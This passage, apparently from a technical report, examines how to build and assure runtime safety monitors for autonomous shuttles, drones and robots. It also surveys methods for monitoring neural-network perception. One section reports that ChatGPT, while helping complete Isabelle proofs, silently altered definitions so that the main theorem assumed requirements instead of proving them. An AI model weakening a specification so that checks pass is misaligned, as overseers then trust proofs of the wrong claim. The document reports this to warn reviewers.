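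Brat and Pai's preliminary recommendations for civil aviation cover all three. Many of them come from Goodloe's list of challenges.

| Question | NASA's recommendations | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the specification valid? | Derive it from validated system requirements and assumptions, including those from safety analyses. Assure its correctness to a level that matches its criticality. | RV-1, RV-7 |
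| Does the code implement it? | Provide an argument, with evidence, that the executable monitor implements the specification. Make requirements traceable to code, and code to requirements. | RV-7.1, RV-4 |
| Does integration preserve it? | Confirm that the monitor's inputs are valid. Ensure that conditions that disable the primary function do not disable the monitor. Ensure that the monitor does not compromise the primary or backup function. | RV-3, RV-5, RV-6 |

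Tracing between requirements and code in both directions shows that every requirement has code and that no code lacks a requirement. This is harder when a tool writes the code, since one formula can turn into many small functions. Goodloe's team therefore added labels that carry over from the specification to the generated documentation. The evidence also has to refer to the exact version of the monitor on board. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Muñoz and colleagues, 2020) describes a drone system for which engineers generate new monitors before each flight.

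### Is the specification valid?

A monitor cannot evaluate "do not hit a pedestrian". Goodloe notes that "maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is more precise, but may not be what the safety expert wanted. One way to find errors in a specification is to work out simple properties that any correct version must have, then use a theorem prover to check that they hold. Goodloe's team did this with a rule for keeping two aircraft a safe distance apart. The rule depends on the aircraft's relative position and velocity, and should give the same result whichever aircraft applies it. An automated prover confirmed this and many other properties, but a few that involved continuous mathematics needed an interactive prover and human experts.

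The same technique can be tried on the shuttle. Its developers might specify that the monitor signals when, in two successive scans, an object is in the path and

d ≤ 40 and v² > 2a(d − 2),

where d is the distance in metres, v is the speed at which the shuttle approaches the object, and a is the deceleration that the controller commands. The inequality holds when a is too small to stop the shuttle two metres short of the object. At 50 km/h and 40 metres, the controller must command at least 2.5 metres per second squared.

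The developers now use a prover to check that the monitor never signals about an object moving away. The proof fails, and the prover returns a counterexample in which a car 20 metres ahead pulls away at 5 metres per second while the controller is not braking. The approach speed v is −5, but squaring removes the minus sign, so v² is 25, which is greater than zero, and the monitor signals. The developers can correct the specification by adding the condition v > 0.

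Tools can also help engineers state requirements precisely. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, converts restricted English into temporal logic, a notation for how conditions must hold over time. Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, used it for a group of experimental rovers. One requirement is that whenever the quality of a rover's position signal is "critical", it must satisfy "low" within one second. There is also a "good" level, and if "low" excludes it, a signal that jumps straight from critical to good violates the requirement although nothing is wrong. An engineer can test such a sequence in FRET's simulator, but has to think of it first.

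Language models can draft specifications too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends checking each draft for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, traceability to the system's requirements and agreement with observed behaviour.

A correct proof may prove the wrong thing. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to help complete a set of proofs about a controller for two connected water tanks. The proof checker Isabelle accepted the enlarged development, which contained no unfinished proofs, but the team found that 16 of 100 definitions and statements had changed materially from their original outline. The main theorem should have derived four requirements from the controller's behaviour. The accepted version still concluded all four, but it derived only the one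 about overflow and assumed the other three.

The overflow monitor had also changed. The original reported a tank as safe only while its level was below capacity, but the revised monitor also reported a full tank as safe, which left no margin for disturbances or measurement error. The theorems about the monitor were still valid, but they now applied to a weaker rule.

The team then rebuilt the proofs with CAPRI, a tool that accepts a change only if the Isabelle prover accepts the result and a separate check confirms that the edits stayed within authorised limits. They completed all ten outstanding proof tasks, but they still have to prove that the controller's actual executions satisfy an assumption of the main theorem. CAPRI cannot check whether an authorised change makes sense. This is only one small project, but it suggests that a safety-case reviewer should read the theorem and its definitions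 as well as the prover's result.

### Does the code implement the specification?

Copilot, a monitoring framework that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers, generates the code from the specification. Engineers describe each quantity as a stream of values over time, and a compiler turns this into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops or recursion. This makes the code's running time predictable, which helps answer the defeater about late checks. *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) connects Copilot to FRET through a tool called Ogma, so engineers can generate monitors directly from structured requirements.

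Generating the code removes manual coding errors, but a fault in the compiler could affect every monitor. Scott and colleagues did not have the time or money to prove the whole compiler correct, so they built CopilotVerifier, which checks each compiled program against its own specification. This approach is called translation validation.

Their main example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, turns the heating on below 18°C and turns it off above 21°C. The specification describes an endless sequence of temperatures, whereas the C program stores only five and overwrites the oldest at each step. The proof has three parts:

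1. At the start, the specification and the program have the same five values.
2. If their values match at any step, they also match after the next step.
3. At every step, both trigger the same actions with the same data.

By induction, the two behave identically for as long as they run. The verifier breaks the proof into small goals for an automated solver, five for the starting values and 44 for the steps. Of those 44, 30 check that the program never reads or writes outside its array.

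Running the verifier on Copilot's own test examples exposed memory errors, incorrect code and differences in meaning between the specification language and the compiled code. In one case, the specification language defined the sign of zero as 0, but the compiled code returned 1. A monitor that used the sign of a speed to detect movement could have treated a stationary object as a moving one. The developers have fixed these bugs.

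By default, the proof shows that the C code performs the same floating-point operations as the specification in the same order, but not that rounding errors are harmless. It relies on the Clang compiler and on the tools' models of both languages. It covers only code compiled without optimisation, so a team that turns optimisation on for the vehicle has to trust Clang to preserve the program's behaviour.

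The engine in R2U2, the Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, evaluates formulas in temporal logic, and engineers can usually add a property by compiling a new formula without changing the engine. The evidence therefore has to cover the engine and the formula compiler instead of newly generated C code for each monitor. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier (2025), in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, stress that such a monitor also has to meet the system's timing and resource limits. They have reduced R2U2's overhead in a version written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors.

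### Does integration preserve it?

A correct monitor can still disturb the system it watches, for example by taking processor time from the control software. Ideally, a theorem would rule out such interference, but Goodloe's team had no general theory of this kind in 2016 and relied on design choices instead. Copilot monitors sample existing data, so engineers do not have to insert code into the primary function, but a monitor may miss a change that comes and goes between two samples. On suitable aircraft operating systems, the monitors run in separate partitions with their own time and memory, which stops a monitor's crash or missed deadline from affecting the control software. This separation does not resolve conflicts between recovery actions when several monitors signal at once.

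Scott and colleagues describe the evidence a team supplied for monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A CopilotVerifier proof showed that the C code matched the specification. Randomised tests and measurement tools supported the claim that the monitors used limited time and memory, and further randomised tests supported the claim that they would not crash. This was evidence that the monitors could fly safely on the drones, but it did not measure how many dangerous mode changes they would catch.

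### What the rover case demonstrated

Sljivo and colleagues went further by connecting monitors to a safety case. Their rovers run on NASA's core Flight System, a framework in which separate applications exchange messages over a shared software bus. One hazard was that a rover might miscalculate its own position and hit an obstacle. A statistical filter smoothed the noisy position readings, but a few very wrong readings could distort its output. The team added two checks to catch these readings, and the safety case started from an estimate that the checks would stop 99% of them.

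The team wrote the requirements in FRET, generated a Copilot monitor from them and ran R2U2 alongside it. In the test, one rover stood on a table for a minute before the team moved it around by hand. As the team expected, the Copilot monitor recorded violations when the position and speed estimates became implausible. R2U2's output showed that the signal-quality requirement held except during startup. The results also appeared live on the ground-control screens.

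The test showed a working path from a hazard in the safety case to a formal requirement, then to a running monitor and data on the ground. It did not check the 99% estimate, which would have required many readings known to be faulty. The team was also not yet feeding the monitors' data back into the safety case automatically.

The argument that R2U2 would not interfere with the control software was mainly architectural. R2U2 is a separate application that requires no changes to the control code, and it ran only once per second to limit the extra load. The shuttle travels 14 metres in a second, so an emergency-braking monitor would have to run much more often, and its developers would need to measure the load.

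### A compact argument for the shuttle monitor

The shuttle's developers could claim that, within the operating domain, the monitor signals in time whenever an object blocks the path and the controller is not braking hard enough to stop the shuttle before it reaches the object. The evidence in the table is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification captures the danger. | Links to the hazard analysis; proofs of eight expected properties; review by braking engineers | A child about to step off the kerb is not yet in the path. | Narrow the claim to objects in the path, and lower the speed limit near schools and stops. |
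| The LiDAR software supplies correct distances and speeds. | The geometric detection guarantee; 2,000 track trials without a miss | Few trials used small, dark objects. | Add trials at each distance and light level. |
| The C code implements the specification. | A CopilotVerifier proof for the installed version | The proof does not cover rounding errors. | Test values just above and below the signalling threshold. |
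| The monitor works on the shuttle without disturbing it. | A separate computer; a longest measured check of 0.1 seconds; tests that crash the controller and the monitor in turn | Dirt on the shared LiDAR could mislead both. | Open |

The side claim is that these four claims are sufficient. The justification is that the LiDAR software measures the object, the specification defines when the measurements require a signal, the code applies that definition, and the installed computer runs the code in time, so an error in any of these steps would make one of the four claims false. To show that the trials are representative, the developers would have to compare the tested objects, weather and light with records from the route.

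The formal proof covers only the short rule that turns distances and speeds into a signal. The evidence for the larger program, which groups LiDAR returns into objects, comes mostly from trials, and even 2,000 trials without a miss would show only that the true miss rate is below about 1 in 670, at 95% confidence. Because the defeater in the last row is still open, the developers cannot treat the controller and the monitor as independent. Until they resolve it, perhaps with a second sensor of a different type, they have to assume in the safety case that some failures will affect both.

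## Measuring monitors of learned perception

The shuttle's obstacle monitor uses geometric rules, which can find a solid object but cannot recognise a person or read a traffic light. The shuttle needs cameras and a neural network for those tasks. Suppose the neural network detects people near the kerb so that the shuttle can slow down before one steps off. If the network misses a child, it outputs an image with nobody marked, just as it would for an empty pavement.

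In testing, engineers can count such misses because people have labelled every image with the right answer. In service the right answer is unavailable, as it was for the underwater vehicle's obstacle distances. A more reliable way of finding people could supply it, but then the shuttle could use that method in place of the network. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding pedestrians in camera images in uncontrolled settings requires neural networks. The monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs of a miss, and the safety case needs measurements of how well those signs work.

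### Signs that a network may be wrong

One sign of a possible perception error is that an image differs from the training data. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple detector of such differences for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and raises an alert if any value is extreme compared with the training images. Other detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs an image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Simple image statistics work well for detecting fog, darkness and faulty cameras, but all four of Dario's measurements may be normal for an image of a child in an unusual pose.

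Other detectors estimate the network's uncertainty. The network's own confidence score takes the least computing, but it is often high when the network is wrong. In Monte Carlo dropout, the computer runs the network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the answers vary. An ensemble compares the answers of several separately trained networks. Both methods multiply the computing work for each image. Ferreira and colleagues find that approximate uncertainty methods are either still too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

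A monitor can also check the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Dario and colleagues record the ranges of these numbers for training images in which the network correctly finds a runway. In flight, a value outside those ranges triggers the monitor. The result depends heavily on which layer is monitored, and researchers have not agreed on how to choose it.

Where a vehicle has several sensors, the monitor can check whether they agree. For example, LiDAR can show that the camera network has marked a solid wall as open road. LiDAR provides strong evidence about shape and distance, but it cannot confirm the number on a speed-limit sign. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares different perception networks and adds a detector of unfamiliar scenes. Both monitors worked in an initial qualitative evaluation, but the team had not yet validated the automatic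 switch to a fallback.

The most direct approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's failures, using examples of its successes and failures. This requires labelled failures, and the second model may not recognise kinds of failure missing from its training data.

The survey does not rank these approaches, because researchers have evaluated them in different ways and obtained conflicting results. In an earlier benchmark by Ferreira and others, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. Part of the disagreement is about what a detector should detect.

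### Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous

Detectors of unfamiliar images rest on the assumption that a network works well on images like its training data and badly on others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show how this assumption can fail. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car designed for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may be unfamiliar, because few training images contain it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data covered adequately, in which case the detector would accept the sign and the car would misread it.

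The opposite mistake is also common, because networks often give correct outputs for unfamiliar images. Many errors are harmless, such as mistaking a tree for a lamp post. The following invented counts for the shuttle's camera network show how much the three categories can differ.

| 10,000 test images | Correct output | Harmless error | Dangerous error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 8,820 | 150 | 30 | 9,000 |
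| Unfamiliar image | 800 | 130 | 70 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,620 | 280 | 100 | 10,000 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would signal 1,000 times. It would catch 200 of the 380 errors, including 70 of the 100 dangerous ones, and its other 800 signals would be for correct outputs. A perfect detector of errors would signal 380 times and catch every dangerous error, but 280 of those signals would be unnecessary for safety.

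Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this with real networks. They used 54 combinations of three standard image collections, nine kinds of unfamiliar data for each, and two network designs. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliarity and counted the network errors it missed. It did best when the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no category for, since the network is always wrong about these, but it still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of those tests. It did worse on altered images, such as blurred ones, and on images designed to deceive the network.

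The paper also compared six real monitors. Their ranking for detecting unfamiliar images differed from their ranking for detecting errors, so a developer who picked a monitor by its published score on unfamiliar images could pass over one that detects errors better.

Checking for unfamiliar inputs is still worthwhile because it can reveal conditions that nobody tested. Dario and colleagues arrange three monitors in series. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operating domain, the second checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the third checks for signs of error inside the network. When the team added artificial fog or blur to test images, the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so only the second and third monitors could have detected the change. The first check was useful before any flight because it showed that only 7,868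 of the 12,212 images in a public training set, about 64%, fell within the operating domain the team had defined.

### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

An error count does not show what happens to the vehicle. The same four researchers, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose to score the consequences instead. Let S be a score for how safe the events after an image are, and M a score for how far the vehicle progresses with its mission. Averaged over the operating domain, the three measures are:

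- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor
- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored network, so together they show what share of it the monitor removes. In the invented table, if only dangerous errors count as hazards, the perfect detector of unfamiliar images has a safety gain of 0.007 and a residual hazard of 0.003. Its availability cost is 0.093, because it rejects 930 images that pose no danger.

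Developers can rarely calculate all the consequences of an image, so they have to approximate the scores, and the approximation can determine the result. Guerin and colleagues evaluated two monitors, first as detectors of perception errors and then by their effect on the whole system.

| Test | What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | Perception errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
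| Braking for a pedestrian | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Emergency drone landing | Unsafe landing sites accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not relevant |
| Emergency drone landing | Safety of the site finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not relevant |

In the braking test, a simulated car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The team ran the test 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly between frames. When evaluated as an error detector, it removed about three quarters of the hazard with only a small drawback. In the full simulation, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%.

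The simulation treated an emergency stop as the end of the journey, so a monitor that wrongly rejects only a few frames in every hundred can end almost every run early. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so the 80% partly results from the team's assumptions. The safety figures are based on few accidents, since 15% of 53 runs is about eight, and the monitor prevented about four of them.

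In the emergency-landing test, the drone had to choose a site away from roads and buildings, and the monitor rejected sites that looked unsafe on closer inspection. If it rejected a good site and no other remained, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was, possibly above a road. The monitor seemed to remove about 80% of the hazard when measured across landing sites, but only about a third when measured by the drone's final choice. The safety benefit of an alarm therefore depends on the backup, which needs its own safety argument.

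### A monitor trained on degraded images

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, offer a way to connect detector training to the safety case. Their monitor does not judge whether each answer is right. It estimates whether the current viewing conditions are ones in which the network performs acceptably. They demonstrated it with a network that reads speed-limit signs, in seven steps:

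1. They chose two influences on the camera, haze and blur, and wrote formulas to imitate them. For haze, each pixel x becomes (1 − h)x + hC, where C is the haze colour and h is its strength, from 0 to 1.
2. They took 4,110 images of German speed-limit signs and applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels. This produced 25 datasets with 102,750 images in total. After inspecting the images, they lowered the strongest settings to keep them realistic.
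3. They measured the sign reader's accuracy on each dataset. On the original images it was 98%.
4. They labelled each dataset with a driving mode. At 70% accuracy or more, the car may drive normally. Between 40% and 70% it must limit its speed, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person. The three modes received 15, 7 and 3 datasets.
5. They mixed the images and set aside 82,200 for training and 20,550 for testing.
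6. They trained a second network to predict the driving mode from the image alone.
7. They tested it, and it chose the right mode for 92% of the images.

A safety case benefits because the thresholds come from an analysis of what the vehicle needs, and the response to an alarm is already specified. But the 70% and 40% limits were only examples. A real developer would have to justify them, and a car that misreads three signs in ten would probably not be accepted as driving normally.

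A monitor that always chose normal driving would have scored 60%, compared with the 92% reported, because 15 of the 25 datasets had that label. The 92% figure also doesn't separate missed hazards, such as choosing normal driving in thick haze, from false alarms, such as stopping in clear air. Because the team mixed the images before dividing them, the test contained the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training data, and almost certainly many of the same signs. The result therefore shows that the monitor recognises familiar kinds of degradation, but not that it would cope with unfamiliar ones such as snow on the lens.

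Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss individual errors. If the sign reader is 75% accurate in light haze, every image in the light-haze dataset carries the label for normal driving, including the quarter that the reader gets wrong. Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a feasibility demonstration and plan more realistic tests, including some with haze or blur over only part of an image.

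### Predicting missed people

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, had missed anyone in a given photograph. The monitor compares the detector's internal activations with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and signals when they diverge. The photographs in the training set, about 64,000 in all, were labelled to show whether YOLOv8 had found every person, and the team set some of them aside to choose the monitor's threshold.

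The team measured how often a randomly chosen failure received a stronger alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50%. The trained monitor reached 92.9%, while three detectors of unfamiliar images reached 52% to 54%. Those three had not learned from labelled failures, which gave the trained monitor an advantage. But the result fits the count table, because the test photographs resembled the training data, so most failures occurred on familiar images.

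The team then set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. Without the monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the photographs. With the monitor, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the accepted photographs. The second figure leaves out people in rejected photographs, so a vehicle would still need a safe response when the monitor rejects an image.

With the same threshold, the benefit was much smaller for new kinds of images. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, the share of people found rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. For bad weather alone, the category most relevant to a vehicle, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives about 85% for new kinds of images as well, which its results contradict.

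A false-alarm rate of 5% may also be far too high for a vehicle. At ten images per second, the shuttle's monitor would reject a good image every two seconds on average. Vardal and colleagues suggest waiting for several high-risk images before warning. This would remove isolated false alarms, but waiting for five images would take half a second, in which the shuttle would travel about seven metres. Waiting would also help less if the false alarms came in runs, as they may when low sun affects the camera for a whole street.

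### Calculating an alarm threshold

Most of these detectors produce a score, and the developers have to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set the threshold so that the average probability of a miss stays below a chosen limit, ε, without any assumption about how the detector works. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to robot warnings. A simple version for the shuttle runs as follows:

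1. Collect n cases in which the camera network failed, for example by missing a person, and record the alarm score in each case. A higher score means a stronger alarm.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let k be the integer part of ε(n + 1), and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score. The monitor signals at or above it.
3. Assume that the next failure is exchangeable with the n examples, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Its score then has the same chance of taking any of the n + 1 places in the ranking.
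4. The monitor misses the new failure only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it in one of the lowest k places. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most ε. Tied scores can only reduce it.

With 99 failures and a limit of 5%, k is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The developers set the threshold at the fifth-smallest score, and the probability of missing the next failure is 5/100, or 5%. With fewer than 19 failures, k would be zero, and the monitor could meet the limit only by signalling constantly. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 999 failures, which may be hard to collect if the network rarely fails.

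The calculation does not limit false alarms, so the guaranteed miss rate alone doesn't show whether a monitor is useful. In a test with robot grasping, Luo and colleagues set the miss limit at 5% and measured 5% misses and 11% false alarms. When they allowed 10% misses, false alarms fell to 4%. When they replaced the detector's score with random numbers, misses still stayed within the limit, but the system gave an alarm in 90% to 95% of the safe cases.

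Several recent robot monitors have a guaranteed limit on false alarms during successful runs but not on missed failures, because their developers set the threshold using only successful runs, which are easier to collect than failures. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this method for a two-armed robot, and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses it for robots that follow written instructions. A reviewer of a safety case therefore has to check which of the two error rates a "guaranteed" threshold covers.

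### What the 5% does and does not promise

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 failures that the developers might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports experiments in which many individual thresholds had miss rates above the limit even though the average met it. For the shuttle, if the failures are independent, about 44% of possible sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%, and almost one in ten would produce a rate above 8%. The developers have only one set and cannot tell whether it is one of these. If they used the second-smallest score instead of the fifth, they could be about 96% confident that their own threshold's true miss rate was below 5%, but the monitor would raise more false alarms.

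The figure is also an average over driving conditions. If 90% of failures occur by day and the monitor misses 3% of them, it could miss 23% of the failures at night and still average 5%. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for night, but they need enough night-time failures to do so. Luo and colleagues leave guarantees for particular conditions, such as rain, to future work.

The examples must also come from separate encounters. Ninety-nine consecutive images of one missed pedestrian amount to little more than a single failure, so Luo and colleagues drew one sample from each driving scene. The guarantee does not rule out related failures in service. They think such failures matter little to a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but they may matter to a company whose whole fleet could miss hazards on the same foggy morning.

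### What a new environment does to the guarantee

Suppose the shuttle's developers collected their 99 failures in summer, and the fifth-smallest score was 0.42. In the first winter, snow covers the pavement, and the network fails to detect people in pale coats while still reporting high confidence in its output. These failures have lower alarm scores, and 30% of them fall below 0.42, so the monitor misses 30% of failures instead of 5%. The summer calculation was correct, but it assumed that later failures would be exchangeable with the summer ones, and the winter failures are not. Retraining the camera network can also break this assumption.

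The guarantee still holds if only the network's failure rate changes, because the calculation uses only failures. If rain produced ten times as many failures with the same distribution of scores, the monitor would still miss 5% of them. But the number of missed failures would rise tenfold, so the safety case has to include the failure rate as well as the miss rate.

A test that detects a change in the environment may not show how much the change has harmed a model's predictions. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each model gave a set of possible answers that should have contained the right one at a guaranteed rate. After the same change in conditions, the actual rate fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard tests detected the change in all eight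 tasks, but their results had almost no relation to the size of the drop. Supply chains differ greatly from street scenes, but the method makes the same mathematical assumption in both.

A driving simulation shows the same dependence on assumptions. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the simulated car finished all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception but only 9 with a learned perception network. A runtime correction based on a model of the network's errors made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the remaining 12, the network made errors outside that model, so the safety theorem did not apply. Researchers are now designing detectors for changed conditions. *SAFECAST* (2026), for example, studies robots whose images or instructions differ from those used in training.

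In the shuttle's safety case, exchangeability belongs in the side claim that connects the 99 failures to the 5% miss rate, and snow is a defeater for that claim. The developers could exclude snow from the operating domain until they collect new failures and recalculate the threshold. If the network misses one person in 100 in snow, collecting 99 failures would take about 9,900 encounters. Staged trials would be faster, but the developers would then have to show that actors crossing a snowy test track produce the same distribution of alarm scores as pedestrians on the route.

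## Switching in time

A monitor can detect every hazard and still fail to prevent an accident if it signals too late for the backup to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup function can still keep the system safe. A state includes everything that determines how the system will move, such as its position and speed. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the set with two conditions. If the backup takes over in a given state and runs for a fixed time, the system must stay safe throughout that time and end in a state where the backup can keep it safe indefinitely. Without the second condition,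 the set could include states from which the backup prevents a crash during the fixed time but not afterward.

For the invented shuttle, the backup is braking and the final state is a standstill. If the shuttle approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at a, its state is recoverable when the distance d satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2a).

At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), braking at 6 m/s², the shuttle needs about 16.1 metres to stop. When it is 15 metres from an obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but its state is no longer recoverable because it cannot stop in time.

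The set depends on the backup. From 15 metres the shuttle might still steer around the obstacle, but its backup only brakes, so that state is outside the set. Worn brakes make the set smaller. For complex machines, engineers can often calculate only part of the true set. Using that part is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary.

### Deriving the switching rule

Suppose the monitor checks the system at intervals of Δ, and let D be the longest delay between a measurement and the moment the backup takes effect. D includes sensing, computing, communication and the response of the brakes or motors. If the monitor lets the primary function continue now, its next chance to signal comes after Δ, and the backup takes effect after Δ + D. Until then, the primary function may issue any command it is capable of issuing. The monitor should therefore let it continue only if

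Reach(x, Δ + D) ⊆ R,

where x is the current state, R is the recoverable set, and Reach(x, Δ + D) contains every state the system could reach from x within that time. Otherwise, the monitor signals a failover.

Suppose the condition first fails at time t. It held at the previous check, at t − Δ, so every state the system could reach up to t + D was recoverable. The backup takes effect by t + D, so it starts from a recoverable state. This argument requires the system to start in a state that passes the check.

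Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) prove a version of this rule in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots. Their backup runs at least once every Δ, so they look ahead by 2Δ. Like Bansal and colleagues' theorem, the proof assumes nothing about the quality of the primary function, but it does assume that the backup can keep the system in the safe set forever and that the state estimates are accurate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that such a guarantee holds only if the switching logic and the backup controller run in every control cycle. If the monitor skips one check, the actual interval between checks is 2Δ.

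### How early the shuttle must detect an obstacle

An invented latency budget for the shuttle lists the longest time each step may take:

| Step | Longest time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next LiDAR scan | 0.10 s |
| Second scan, which the monitor's rule requires | 0.10 s |
| Check on the monitor's computer | 0.10 s |
| Message to the brakes | 0.05 s |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 0.15 s |
| Total | 0.50 s |

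At 13.9 m/s, the shuttle travels about 6.9 metres in half a second. It then needs 16.1 metres to brake, so the obstacle must be at least about 23 metres away when it becomes detectable. With a total delay of 1.5 seconds, the distance rises to about 37 metres, close to the LiDAR's claimed detection range of 40 metres.

These figures assume that the controller keeps the shuttle's speed constant during the delay, but the switching rule allows for any command, including acceleration. If the shuttle accelerated at 2 m/s² for the half second, it would need 25.7 metres. The developers could avoid most of this increase with a separate, trusted speed limiter.

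Measurement errors add to the distance too. If the LiDAR may overestimate the distance by a metre, the monitor has to signal a metre earlier. If the true speed may be 5% higher than the measured speed, the shuttle needs about two more metres, because speed affects both the delay distance and the braking distance. Road friction usually matters more:

| Available braking | Distance with 0.5 s delay | Distance with 1.5 s delay |
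|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 23 m | 37 m |
| 4 m/s² | 31 m | 45 m |
| 3 m/s² | 39 m | 53 m |

A delay of 1.5 seconds is therefore acceptable on a dry road but not on a wet one where the shuttle can brake at only 4 m/s². At 3 m/s², even the half-second delay leaves less than a metre to spare, and a one-metre error in the measured distance would use up that margin. The shuttle would have to drive more slowly in such conditions, even before it met an obstacle.

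The developers can also use the safety case to calculate a limit on the delay. Subtracting the claimed braking distance of 25 metres from the detection range leaves 15 metres, or about 1.1 seconds at full speed. If they reserve one metre for measurement error and two metres for the gap in front of the obstacle, they have about 0.86 seconds to divide among the steps.

### Checking recoverability on board

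The monitor can use a short formula to check whether a state is recoverable when the only obstacle is stationary and straight ahead. On curved roads or among moving vehicles, it needs a more general method.

Engineers can calculate a region of recoverable states before deployment, so that the monitor only needs to check whether the predicted state lies inside it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. It calculates a separate region for each range of path curvature. During operation, the monitor accepts only states that are recoverable for every curvature the robot may meet while it recovers. This gives the primary function more freedom than a single region that has to cover every possible curvature.

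The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than 10% of the robot's control period. Looking one control step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, but the real robot needed to look further ahead. Calculating safety regions becomes very difficult as the number of variables grows.

Another approach is to simulate the backup during operation. The monitor predicts the next state under the primary function's command, then calculates the path the vehicle would follow if the backup took over there. If the path stays safe and ends in a known safe state, the primary function may continue. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is often practical for complex vehicles and adapts more easily to changed surroundings. However, it needs an accurate model, and prediction errors can grow with the length of the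 path. The simulation also checks only selected points, so engineers need a safety margin to cover the states between them.

Unlike a single simulated path, reachability analysis accounts for wind, uncertain grip and other disturbances. It calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach within given limits on those disturbances. Jäger and colleagues point out that its approximations accumulate, so the calculated set can become much larger than the true one and cause unnecessary failovers. They also consider it hard to guarantee that a detailed calculation will finish in time on a small onboard computer, so engineers usually do it beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues describe faster methods that enclose the reachable states in simple boxes and can run within the control loop, but give looser estimates.

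How conservative the monitor is also depends on how many switching times it checks. In a method called model predictive shielding, the monitor checks whether the primary function can safely continue for one more interval before the backup takes over. Another method, gatekeeper, checks many switching times and chooses the latest safe one. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulated corridor, where a robot had to reach a goal while an obstacle as wide as the corridor passed through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup moved the robot into a side pocket.

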